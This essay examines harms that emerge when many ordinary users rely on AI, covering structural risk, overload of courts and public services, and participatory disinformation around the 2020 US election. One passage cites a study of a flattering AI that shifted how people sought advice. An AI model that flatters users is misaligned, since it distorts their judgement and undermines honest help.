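# Harms that arise from many ordinary AI users rather than one bad actor

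## How harm can arise when no user means any

Aggregate harm is harm that arises, or becomes serious, only when many people's actions combine. Traffic jams and overfishing are examples, since no single driver or boat causes them and hardly anyone wants them. General-purpose AI systems such as chatbots can cause the same kind of harm because they make writing, asking questions and publishing easy for everyone at once.

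Companies that offer AI systems publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do. A typical prohibition concerns a person with a bad purpose, such as a fraudster, or a request that is dangerous whoever sends it, such as one for a nerve gas recipe. Aggregate harm may involve neither. Most people who contribute to it are benign users, who use an AI system for an ordinary purpose and intend no harm. They do not break intent-based rules, which prohibit only use that is meant to deceive or do harm.

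### Misuse and intent

Misuse is intentional by definition. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and exclude accidents and incompetent use. They acknowledge that the term is contentious because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also places the fault with the user, who supplies the harmful objective, while the AI system may be doing exactly what the user asked.

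The usual remedies follow from the definition. Anderljung and Hazell list filters on requests, identity checks on customers, and loss of access for people who abuse a system. These work only when there is a person to catch or an output to block. A few of their other suggestions, such as making it slightly harder for people to share articles they haven't read, apply to everyone and don't depend on there being a culprit.

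Intent also comes in degrees. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted more than 200 recorded AI incidents into intentional and unintentional harm, but acknowledged that many real cases involve negligence or reckless disregard, which fall between the two. A commenter on the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrowed a finer scale from law, which goes from intent to oblique intent (the person knows the harm will follow as a side effect), recklessness (they know it might), negligence (they should have known it might) and finally accident (they could not have known).

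Aggregate harm is hard to place anywhere on this scale, because each step concerns what one person knew about the results of their own act. A resident who uses a chatbot to write an objection to a building project may know that the planning office is struggling, but one more letter makes no noticeable difference to it.

### What the split into misuse and accident leaves out

By 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents, in which a system causes harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that people who use this division consider only the last step before the harm, and look for one person, a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have prevented it by behaving better. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology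 changes people's incentives and the environment in which they act.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier triggered the avalanche.

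In a structural case, changing one agent's behaviour leaves the risk roughly the same, which gives a workable way to tell aggregate harm from other kinds. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent, a program that acts on its owner's behalf, which sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for other customers. The owner means no harm, but this is an ordinary accident because switching off that one agent ends the harm. If fifty thousand correctly configured agents each checked a price once a minute, they would together send three million queries an hour, and switching off any one of them would barely reduce the total.

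Writers have since used "structural risk" to mean several different things. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats it primarily as a perspective on any risk, including misuse and accidents. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post's plainest example is fossil fuel use, which changes the climate even though engines work as designed and no single actor deliberately misuses them. Aggregate harm is a narrower idea because it requires many contributors. A nuclear standoff that AI makes less stable is a structural problem but not an aggregate harm, because it involves only a handful of governments.

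### Four mechanisms

Several recent papers argue that AI help can add up to harm even when each instance is acceptable. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a single toxic output, which a developer can fix in the model, with a million coherent submissions that break no policy but swamp a government agency. The claim is easier to judge if we separate the ways it could come true.

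One way harm can arise without intent is simple addition. If N uses each do a small harm averaging h, the total is N × h, which can be large even when h is tiny. Suppose ten million people ask the same assistant for help with an opinion essay, and its answers pull each of them slightly toward the same arguments. No essay is worse for it, but public debate loses some of its variety. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why that could matter. According to this eighteenth-century result, a group judges better than its members only if their errors are not strongly correlated. Rare failures also add up, as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. At one failure per million conversations, a billion conversations produce a thousand failures.

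Overload differs because the harm stays near zero until the total exceeds some capacity. A planning office can read 200 objections a month, and residents used to send about 150. With AI's help they send 250, all sincere and relevant, and the backlog grows by 50 letters a month. Such an AI-driven surge is called flooding. Großmann observes that many institutions have relied, without planning to, on the time and labour that a submission used to require. The 201st letter is no different from the first, so reading the letters more carefully will not identify one that caused the backlog.

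Harm can also arise through feedback, when one person's output becomes another's input. A walker asks a chatbot whether a footpath is open, gets a wrong answer and posts it in good faith on a hiking forum. The next walker's chatbot finds the post and repeats the mistake, now citing the post as a source. Großmann cites a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues as evidence that such loops can escalate. Police sent to an area observe more crime there, and more police are sent because of the new records. The loop can escalate even when the records are accurate wherever officers are present. It ran inside one institution rather than among thousands of users, but it shows that honest inputs don't prevent escalation.

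Finally, a few organisers may direct the efforts of many sincere people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 US election, coordinated activists flooded local offices with public-records requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. Someone who files one such request is exercising an ordinary right and may well believe that it will expose wrongdoing. The organisers may intend to deceive, but a rule against deceptive intent could reach them and still leave most of the requests in place. Campaigns of this type that spread misleading claims are called participatory disinformation.

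The argument that large numbers of benign human users can together cause harm so far rests mostly on plausible mechanisms and a few precedents from before the spread of AI. Großmann's most detailed case of acceptable parts making a harmful whole is a small hacking group whose target is built on unfamiliar software. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each piece of help is permissible, but together they make the intrusion feasible. The example supports the general point, but here one ill-meaning group combines the pieces, so a provider who connected its requests would find a culprit, as it would not with the requests of ten million essay writers. Großmann also cites simulations by De Marzo and colleagues in which AI agents conform to one another until the population holds the opposite of its members' default position. That is closer to the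 many-user case, although the members are programs.

### One person many times, or many people once

Accumulation and aggregation often share a name in this literature. Accumulation happens to one person over repeated use, while aggregation happens across many people, each of whom may have used the system only once.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) introduced the term "accumulative" to the debate, applying it to whole societies. The paper contrasts the familiar picture of a sudden AI catastrophe with an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. This hypothesis is broader than aggregate harm because the disruptions include deliberate attacks as well as side effects. Kasirzadeh defends the proposed causal pathway by analysing how social systems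 depend on one another, but no one has observed such a collapse.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply the term "accumulative AI risk" at the level of individual conversations, to risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of a user's exchanges with AI. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing forbidden, but together the replies may make other readings of the quarrel harder to consider.

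Accumulation leaves part of the evidence in one person's history, so a reviewer who read all of it might see the pattern, whereas aggregation can cause harm even when every history looks fine. The two can also occur together, and Li and colleagues remark in passing that modest effects may become consequential across large populations.

### Why such harm is hard to see

Li and colleagues argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when their safety assessments prioritize vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They call this main claim the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They do not rank slow harms above catastrophic ones, but they reject the inference that a system is safe for sustained use because no sampled answer was unacceptable. They give three reasons for the neglect, and each has a counterpart when the harm is spread across many people.

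The first is how easily a harm can be noticed and observed. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves nothing similar to inspect. Hoffmann reports the same difficulty with public databases of AI incidents, which depend on journalism and on events that someone can date. Harm to education from overreliance on AI, for instance, rarely takes the form of an incident.

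The second problem is attribution. If a user grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Responsibility is even harder to assign across a population, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of the consequences. It matches 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms, which the paper defines as damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The paper's explanation is that social system harms fall on everyone, so no single injured party can hold the company to account. Since companies write these filings for investors, the gap shows which risks they expect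 to pay for, not how much harm occurs.

The third reason is that effects on people are harder to measure than a model's outputs. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score, but researchers studying people have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a subgroup that suffers badly. Conversely, an effect too small to detect in any one person may show up only in the average.

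Repeated use can also strengthen learning or provide useful support, so heavy use is not in itself a sign of harm. Li and colleagues say an assessment must name an adverse outcome and then examine whether AI use is related to it. The studies they cite support this caution. One found that AI companions momentarily reduced loneliness over a week of use; another found that three weeks with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, the assigned types of chatbot use had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the experiment did not randomise how much they used it, so their troubles may have led to the heavier use.

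### The case for a narrower idea of safety

There is a serious case against extending safety rules to harms of this kind. Such rules exist to stop severe harm that someone can trace to a source, and the word "safety" stops being useful if every social side effect counts as a safety failure. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace this view to safety science, which calls a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Those harms are typically direct, immediate and physical. In discussions of AI, they write, the word has come to cover other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mood and wellbeing. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit had stretched safety to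 "Pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good overall. They note that it can draw attention to neglected harms but has also set parts of the field against one another.

A related argument is that societies adapt on their own, as they did to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI gives institutions only years to adjust, while earlier technologies gave them decades. They may be right, but they don't measure the difference.

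The objection conflates how severe a harm is with whether it can be attributed to anyone. Climate change is severe, even though no one can attribute it to a particular motorist. The lack of a culprit is a good reason not to punish anyone, but the harm can still be serious.

Großmann responds to a version of the objection that concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In this version, alignment is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, not every negative effect of AI. Großmann replies that this depends on people being able to tell beforehand which risks are catastrophic. Minor shifts in a society may grow, combine and pass a tipping point that hardly anyone saw coming.

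That answer refutes the idea that small effects are safe to ignore because they are small. But it gives no way to choose which ones to watch, and taken alone it would justify watching all of them, as the objector feared. Großmann supplies part of the missing limit earlier in the same paper, warning that "misalignment" becomes a catch-all if people infer it from bad outcomes after the fact, and asking them to fix the standard beforehand, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Claims of aggregate harm need a standard fixed in advance too. Someone who says that ordinary AI use is harming a planning office should be able to point to a backlog and give some reason for thinking that AI use caused it.

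## What research on participatory disinformation found

The best-documented cases of many sincere people producing a harm together come from politics on social media, mostly before chatbots were widely used. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads deliberately for gain, often political. In participatory disinformation, political elites, influencers and ordinary people build and spread misleading claims together, and many of them believe what they post. These believers are the closest precedent for the benign users of an AI system, so it matters how many of them were sincere and how much of the harm depended on them.

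### From paid trolls to sincere crowds

After the 2016 US election, research on disinformation often focused on automated accounts ("bots") and paid impostors ("trolls"). Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, argued that this left out people who spread a campaign's messages without knowing the campaign existed. They took the term "unwitting agents" from Ladislav Bittman, a disinformation officer who defected to the United States in 1968. Bittman wrote that a single deception achieved little. He also wrote that a campaign needed a core of plausible, checkable information to distort, which implies that a true post can serve a disinformation campaign.

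The paper compares three campaigns with different amounts of central control. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg ran the most tightly controlled one, using more than 3,000 Twitter accounts. Supervisors gave staff lists of topics for each shift. About 300 accounts posing as Black activists or white conservatives drew 85% of the retweets of the agency's English-language posts. Even in this campaign, the staff depended on real communities. For example, they first tweeted about Black Lives Matter about 18 months after the movement began.

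Another campaign targeted the White Helmets, volunteers who rescued victims of air strikes in rebel-held parts of Syria and filmed what they saw. Hostile accounts called them terrorists and accused them of staging attacks. These accounts outnumbered supportive ones by about 40% and produced roughly three times as many tweets. Most of the busiest accounts seemed to belong to real, unpaid activists, many from anti-war causes. When someone praised the White Helmets, an activist would quote the post and tag a list of allies, who then piled on. Russian state media interviewed and promoted friendly writers. Starbird and colleagues call this campaign "cultivated" because governments encouraged a community they did not run.

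The least coordinated case was the conspiracy theories that follow mass shootings and terrorist attacks, which people developed without anyone prompting them. After the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando, several users argued over whether it was a hoax or a "false flag", a real attack blamed on the wrong people. They settled on the false flag because it fitted the emerging evidence better. Websites, some state-run, then published such theories and kept them in circulation.

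Facebook's rule at the time applied to coordinated groups that hid who they were, so it covered the trolls in St Petersburg but not activists posting sincerely under their own names. Starbird and colleagues suggest that platforms could judge a post by the purpose of the campaign it belongs to. They concede that this would mean removing sincere people's posts and limiting free speech somewhat.

### Three claims of voter fraud

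During 2020, President Donald Trump repeatedly said the coming election would be rigged, and his campaign urged supporters to join an "Army for Trump" and collect evidence of fraud. Starbird and other researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford gathered more than a billion tweets about voting from August 2020 onwards. They picked three false or misleading claims that had each drawn more than 25,000 tweets. For each, they plotted the tweets over time, sorted the influential accounts by number of followers, and read the important posts closely. They chose the claims to illustrate different patterns, so the cases can show how such a claim grows but not how common each pattern is.

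Sonoma County, California, lawfully threw away old envelopes from the 2018 election. On 25 September Elijah Schaffer, a journalist at the right-wing outlet The Blaze with 245,000 followers, posted photos of them from an unnamed source. The photos supposedly showed more than 1,000 mail-in ballots in a dumpster, and Schaffer added, "Big if true." About five hours later the Gateway Pundit, a partisan news site, ran the story as an exclusive. Three-quarters of all tweets about the claim either repeated Schaffer's post or linked to that article. Donald Trump Jr, who had 5.6 million followers, joined in after the claim had begun to spread.

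The person who sent in the photos may well have believed the story. It is less clear whether Schaffer did. Prochaska, Duskin and colleagues report in *Mobilizing Manufactured Reality* (2023) that Schaffer appeared to have doubts within about half an hour, when Schaffer realised that California had not yet sent out its ballots. Schaffer then backed away from the claim without correcting it, and added that this sort of thing seemed to happen often.

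The claim known as SharpieGate began with voters. On election day, 3 November, a Chicago voter with few followers and no clear politics tweeted that a machine had struggled with a ballot marked with a Sharpie felt-tip pen. Nobody responded. Half an hour later, a conservative media personality in Chicago told 22,500 followers to bring their own pens. In Arizona, one voter posted a photo of ink bleeding through a ballot and asked, "Electioneering?", and another warned people to bring a pen. The ink did bleed through, but election officials had designed the ballots so that this did not affect the count.

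The accusation of fraud became dominant after Fox News projected that Joe Biden had won Arizona. An activist with 41,500 followers wrote that poll workers had handed out Sharpies knowing the machines would not read them. An Arizona woman with fewer than 500 followers shared a video making a similar claim, added that officials had done it on purpose, and begged the president's press secretary to listen. Users retweeted her post almost 9,000 times. On 4 November the conservative organiser Charlie Kirk shared both posts, and later that day the lobbyist Matt Schlapp told followers that the pens could have invalidated huge numbers of votes, mostly for Trump. Trump's sons repeated the claim, and it drew more than 80,000 tweets in an hour and a half. The Arizona woman seems to have been sincere, since she deleted her posts after reading a correction in the local news.

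The third claim, MaidenGate, came from someone trying to become an influencer. On 10 November a blogger with 86,000 followers, whom the researchers call L, claimed that someone had stolen her mother's vote in Michigan by using an old registration. She asked followers to check whether they were still registered under a previous name, and retweeted those who said they were. Within hours the pundit Michelle Malkin was promoting the claim to her 2.2 million followers. Ali Alexander, a founder of the "Stop the Steal" movement, interviewed L, and his team wrote a guide to filing complaints. The claim spread through more than 140,000 tweets, but no evidence of fraud emerged. Some people who replied to L had probably found real but outdated registrations. L may have believed the story too, but she also gained about 28,000 followers in 13 hours.

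### How elites and audiences feed one another

All three claims grew through the same exchange. Elites predicted fraud, which gave supporters a frame for interpreting events. Supporters then looked for things that fitted it, and some of what they reported was accurate. Influencers picked the most suspicious-looking reports, added explicit or implied accusations, and shared them with larger audiences. Elites cited these reports as proof of what they had predicted, which gave supporters a reason to look for more. Ordinary users also helped the claims reach more prominent people by tagging famous accounts in the hope of a retweet.

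The researchers describe this as cultivation and improvisation rather than central command. Like improvising musicians, participants shared an aim and some loose rules but had no script. The rules were to find a problem with voting, treat it as part of a plot, get an influencer's attention and start again. People could also change roles, as L did by becoming an organiser overnight. Closing the St Petersburg office would have stopped its trolls' output, but no office was producing the reports about pens. Prochaska and colleagues therefore call those at the top "cultivators", where earlier researchers studying the Philippines had used "architects". They saw Trump and his allies sowing doubt and exploiting the response, with less planning than "architects" implies.

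*Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for why so many people read ordinary mishaps in the same way. It starts from a psychological theory in which a frame affects which facts people notice, and new facts can lead people to change the frame. People generally settle on a plausible explanation, which is sensible when they need to act and cannot check everything. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild uses the term "deep story" for a broad account of how the world treats people like oneself, which rests more on feeling than on confirmable facts. The paper proposes that a deep story limits the frames people will consider, so a campaign that shapes the story can mislead them about events that have not happened yet.

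Researchers coded about 1,000 tweets on ten election rumours, five from 2020 and five from 2022. In 2022, machines in Maricopa County, Arizona, failed to read some ballots, and staff told voters to put them in "Box 3" for counting elsewhere. Both the fault and the remedy were real, but many people online took them as more proof of a plot by Democrats. Some now spoke of disenfranchisement instead of fraud but blamed the same people. Elites claimed fraud outright far less often than in 2020 and left the audience to draw the conclusion. The researchers call their results preliminary and give no counts for this comparison. If they are right, a campaign can reach a stage where neither the voter's post nor the influencer's repost contains a false statement.

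### From posts to protests and lawsuits

Prochaska and colleagues studied how such claims move people to act by coding about 950 tweets on the Sonoma ballots, SharpieGate and a claim about Dominion voting machines. They distinguished informal mobilisation, which builds a shared grievance and a common enemy, from tactical mobilisation, which calls for a specific action. People trying in good faith to work out what was happening wrote 15 of the 37 relevant early tweets about SharpieGate, but only three of the 78 most retweeted. Direct claims of fraud made up 16% of the early tweets and 33% of the most retweeted. The numbers are small, but they suggest that accusations spread a claim that had started with honest questions.

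The calls to action then produced new "evidence". Nearly 30,000 tweets carried the phone number of a law firm collecting voters' statements. The firm filed a lawsuit over the pens, but it was later withdrawn. Other posts sent voters to a state website to check their ballots. Some found theirs listed as "cancelled" and took this as proof, but the status referred to mail-in ballots, which officials cancel when someone votes in person. At a protest on 4 November, demonstrators filmed themselves pressing an election employee to comment on the pens, and other users spread the clip as an official admission.

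The Dominion claim began when a clerk in Antrim County, Michigan, failed to update the voting software properly, and the unofficial results showed Biden ahead in a conservative county. The county corrected the figures within two days. An anti-abortion news site had reported the error in fairly neutral terms, but all nine users in the coded sample who quoted its tweet read it as fraud. Republican officials suggested that 47 counties might have the same problem. A lawsuit led to an inspection of the machines, and Michigan's secretary of state at first blocked publication of the findings, but relented after influencers called this a cover-up. The report claimed an error rate of 68%, calculated by dividing the supposed errors in a log by the number of lines in it. Trump said it showed "massive fraud". A hand count then confirmed the county's corrected totals.

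Most of the calls to action about Dominion came from people with large followings. Tactical mobilisation appeared in about 8% of the most retweeted tweets and in none of the early or randomly chosen ones. The data end on 15 December, three weeks before the attack on the US Capitol, so the study cannot show how the claims contributed to the attack. It documents what organisers did with the claims but doesn't measure how many people acted because of them.

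### Charts and AI images

Dhawka and Lutz (2026), in *Data Visualization Influencers*, found the same exchange among people who present themselves as experts. They followed 17 accounts on X during the first 100 days of Trump's second term. From 20,000 posts they extracted 1,427 charts and other data graphics, and coded 252 of them. About 46% named no source. Common tricks included choosing a convenient start date and crediting a president with a change that had other causes. Some charts of border crossings, for example, ignored the effect of Covid-19 restrictions.

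Eight of the 17 accounts advertised an academic background, which gave their charts authority. The pseudonymous account fentasyl supplied charts on immigration that Elon Musk, the owner of X, frequently boosted to an audience of more than 200 million. Another account, DataRepublican, quickly became prominent after Musk drew attention to it, and began producing graphics on federal spending that matched the administration's plans for cuts. The evidence in this case came from skilled intermediaries rather than from voters at a polling place.

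Dhawka and Lutz call these charts propaganda because of their function, whatever the maker intended. They looked for accounts with at least 10,000 followers and a link to right-wing politics, and did not fact-check every chart. Some of the 17 accounts used careful charts to challenge misleading ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about ordinary users or how common the practice is.

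In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined posts from July to September 2024 about the US election. Using separate AI models to detect AI images and AI text, they judged about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts to be AI-generated. The figure for text could easily be wrong, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written posts would produce most of it.

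Chen and colleagues found that about 88,000 of the 415,000 X users who posted images, or roughly one in five, shared at least one made by AI. About 10% of image spreaders accounted for 80% of the AI images. The most influential spreaders were more likely than others to pay for X's premium service, to lean right and to behave like automated accounts. The study counted the people who shared AI images but did not establish who made the images or why. Some may have been obvious jokes, so the results don't show how many people meant to mislead.

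### How much depends on a few accounts

Other research finds the same imbalance, often in a more extreme form. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* cites a finding that 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of the misinformation around the 2016 US election. *Investigating Italian disinformation spreading on Twitter* reports that in the months around the 2019 European elections, some 4,000 users, about a fifth of those who shared disinformation articles, posted more than 90% of the tweets linking to them. Around 9,500 users, nearly half of those involved, posted one such tweet each, which together made up less than 3% of the total.

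Attention is concentrated on a small share of accounts too. In *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, verified accounts made up less than 6% of those posting material from unreliable sources but received about 34% of the retweets. *The voice of few, the opinions of many* (Castioni, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides the people who spread false Covid-19 news into a few active "creators" and a majority of "consumers".

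These influential accounts often belong to real people. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) examined more than 5,000 accounts that repeatedly posted copies of false claims in India. Fewer than 1% were bots, and most of the original content came from verified or politically affiliated accounts. Accounts that had shared misinformation before were more likely to do so again, which would help a platform decide which accounts to watch. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) ranks a small number of content creators at the top, while accounts further down often combine several roles. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) compares 27 ways of ranking accounts to find which would reduce conspiracy content most if a platform could suspend only a limited number of them.

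If so few accounts spread so much of the disinformation, rules aimed at individuals may still work. A rule based on intent would not cover an influencer who sincerely believed the claims, but a rule against repeatedly posting debunked claims would apply whatever the person believed. MaidenGate is some evidence for this. About 70% of the tweets about it repeated, quoted or mentioned L, and the claim faded within days of Twitter suspending her, although the movement went on to other theories.

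SharpieGate is less encouraging. An activist posted the first widely shared accusation of fraud, and Twitter suspended the activist about two hours later. The claim still spread rapidly through other accounts some nine hours later, so at least that influencer was replaceable. It would also have been hard to pick the right people beforehand, because five tweets, with their retweets and quotes, produced half of the claim's overnight growth, and three of the five came from accounts with few followers.

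Many of the figures on concentration also undercount ordinary people's contribution. The Italian and vaccine studies count posts that link to unreliable websites, so they miss a voter's own photo of a smudged ballot. And when a famous account gets thousands of retweets, thousands of people are spreading its post. "Many benign users" therefore fairly describes who supplied much of the raw material and who passed it on, but a few prominent people had far more influence over how it was interpreted.

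The concentration may be less useful to an AI company than to a social media platform. A platform can see which posts are spreading and who started them, but a company whose chatbot helps write a post or draw a picture sees only the request and usually can't tell how many followers the user has.

### What posts reveal about belief

These judgements about sincerity rest mainly on public behaviour. Deleting a post after a correction suggests an honest mistake, but the person may only be embarrassed. A phrase such as "Big if true" may express real uncertainty or protect the writer's reputation while the claim spreads. Better evidence sometimes comes from outside social media, though few cases have an internal report like the Trump campaign's. The campaign's own researchers looked into the Dominion theory and found nothing to support it, so Prochaska and colleagues consider the campaign's continued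 promotion of the theory an unusually clear case of disinformation.

Impostors also study sincere people to copy them. In 2017 Starbird's laboratory published a paper on arguments about Black Lives Matter on Twitter. Shortly afterwards Congress released a list of accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, and the researchers recognised several from their data, including some featured in the paper. When they studied the campaign against the White Helmets, they could not reliably tell activists from foreign agents, and they could not see private messages in which people might have coordinated.

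Observers' own politics can also make an operation harder to recognize. Starbird and colleagues write that when an operation promoted progressive values that team members shared, they began to doubt that it was an operation. They had studied each case for a year or more, and a moderator deciding whether one post is sincere will usually have much less information.

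## When good-faith use of AI overloads public services

Public services can suffer aggregate harm when AI makes it easier for people to do what the law entitles them to do, such as apply for benefits, appeal against decisions or ask to see official records. Their requests can flood a service, as in the earlier example of the planning office. This can happen without any campaign or misleading claim, whereas in the campaigns over the 2020 election, sincere people helped to spread misleading claims.

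### Effort as a hidden limit

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) divides the effort that used to limit requests to public services into three kinds: learning the rules, doing the paperwork and coping with the stress of dealing with officials. A chatbot can reduce all three by explaining a rule in plain language, drafting the letter and helping the user respond to a refusal, and a typical usage policy has no reason to forbid any of this.

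In a simple economic model, people apply when the benefit they expect outweighs the time, effort and money it takes to apply. Suppose an appeal has a one-in-four chance of winning €200, making it worth €50 on average. Someone who would need a day to write it may not bother, but may well make the same claim if a chatbot can draft the appeal in five minutes. Easier access also increased demand before chatbots. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

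The capacity of public services doesn't grow to match the extra demand from AI use. Some budgets assume that many people will never claim what they are entitled to, and some governments knowingly leave obstacles in place because the obstacles hold demand down.

A surge can consist of more requests, longer and more complex requests, or both. A limit of one appeal per person does not prevent someone from submitting a 300-page appeal. If an office receives 1,000 letters a month and the average reading time rises from 20 minutes to 40, staff need about 330 more hours a month to read the same number of letters.

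### Eighty-four possible cases

To see whether such flooding is already happening, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, housing and immigration. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that AI use might be affecting. Further model calls gathered evidence, and a human reviewer checked the results. Each case had to meet three criteria:

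- a plausible way in which AI could make requests cheaper
- evidence of a matching change in demand
- a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that linked the change to AI

The third criterion ruled out the most candidates. In the end, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three.

Officials said AI was involved in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources said so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the overload came from people using a chatbot to write their submissions and doing everything else by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Most cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. The exceptions included people in Brazil who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised groups in the United States that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

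The figure of 84 out of 2,288 doesn't measure how common flooding is, because the researchers asked the model for likely candidates and then kept only surges that someone had publicly linked to AI. Only 25 cases come with figures over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The high share of long texts may also be partly due to AI use being easier to spot in them, since officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a letter but not in a short online form.

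Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no causal or quantitative claim about AI's role, but they argue that a sceptic would have to explain why so many sources, in different countries and services, independently made the same mistake. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but the sources may be less independent than the researchers assume. Officials read the same news, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog that an understaffed office might have had anyway.

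### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants pay no court fees and need no lawyer. Those who cannot wait a year or more for a judgment can file an urgent application for a provisional decision.

Urgent applications to the social court in Duisburg, Germany, rose 53%, from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, according to its annual report, *Pressebericht 2025* (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026). The court attributes much of this to AI, which claimants use to overcome language barriers or because specialist lawyers are scarce. Their filings are often extremely long, and some rely on judgments that don't exist. Across Germany, urgent applications rose 47% in 2025 and ordinary lawsuits 10%, according to a survey by a judges' journal, reported in *Sozialgerichte* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026).

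Judges have to read and check all of this material. In *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the higher social court of the state of Hesse (Hessisches Landessozialgericht) complains that claimants answer its questions incompletely and send more long AI-written text with new false references. It also says that they trust the AI's legal assessment more than the court's.

It is harder to say how much of the increase AI caused. Courts don't count AI-written filings, and claimants rarely label them. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) acknowledges that its estimates therefore rest on judges' experience. The German government told the Bundestag in 2026 that it had no concrete evidence of a recent rise in AI-written filings in other branches of the courts.

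Harsher decisions by job centres, which pay basic income support, are another possible explanation for the rise in cases. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent cases against job centres rose by 125% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and quotes an advocacy group that describes their decisions as increasingly harsh. About a third of the lawsuits against job centres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, so many claimants had good reason to sue. But job centres can't account for the whole increase. In Hesse, cases about health insurance rose by 11% in 2025 and cases about unemployment insurance by 29%, and other bodies make those decisions. The Hessian court also blames the weak economy and the cost of living. Several causes probably contributed, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

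The totals have also been higher in the past. Hesse's social courts received 20,330 new cases in 2025, almost 20% more than in 2024 but fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2020. New cases at the Duisburg court fell similarly before 2025, but its capacity also shrank, from the equivalent of about 33 full-time judges in 2020 to 29 in 2025. Each judge therefore received about 369 new cases in 2025, up from 306 in 2024 and slightly more than the 362 in 2020, when the court's total was higher.

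Even so, Duisburg's backlog grew by only 4.4% in 2025, and the average lawsuit took less time than in 2024. The pressure has increased since then. Hesse received 46% more cases in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and in August the president of the Federal Social Court warned of a blockage in the justice system (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

A court can stop one person from overloading it more easily than many people. In November 2026 Berlin's administrative court stopped submissions from a man who had sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's electronic mailbox, according to beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026). That remedy is little use to a social court whose extra work comes from many claimants, each with their own case.

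### Americans who sue without a lawyer

US federal court records go back further and show the change more clearly. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It had reached 16.8% by fiscal year 2025, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). Between fiscal years 2019 and 2025, the number of self-represented cases grew by 62%, while the number in which both sides had lawyers fell by 3%.

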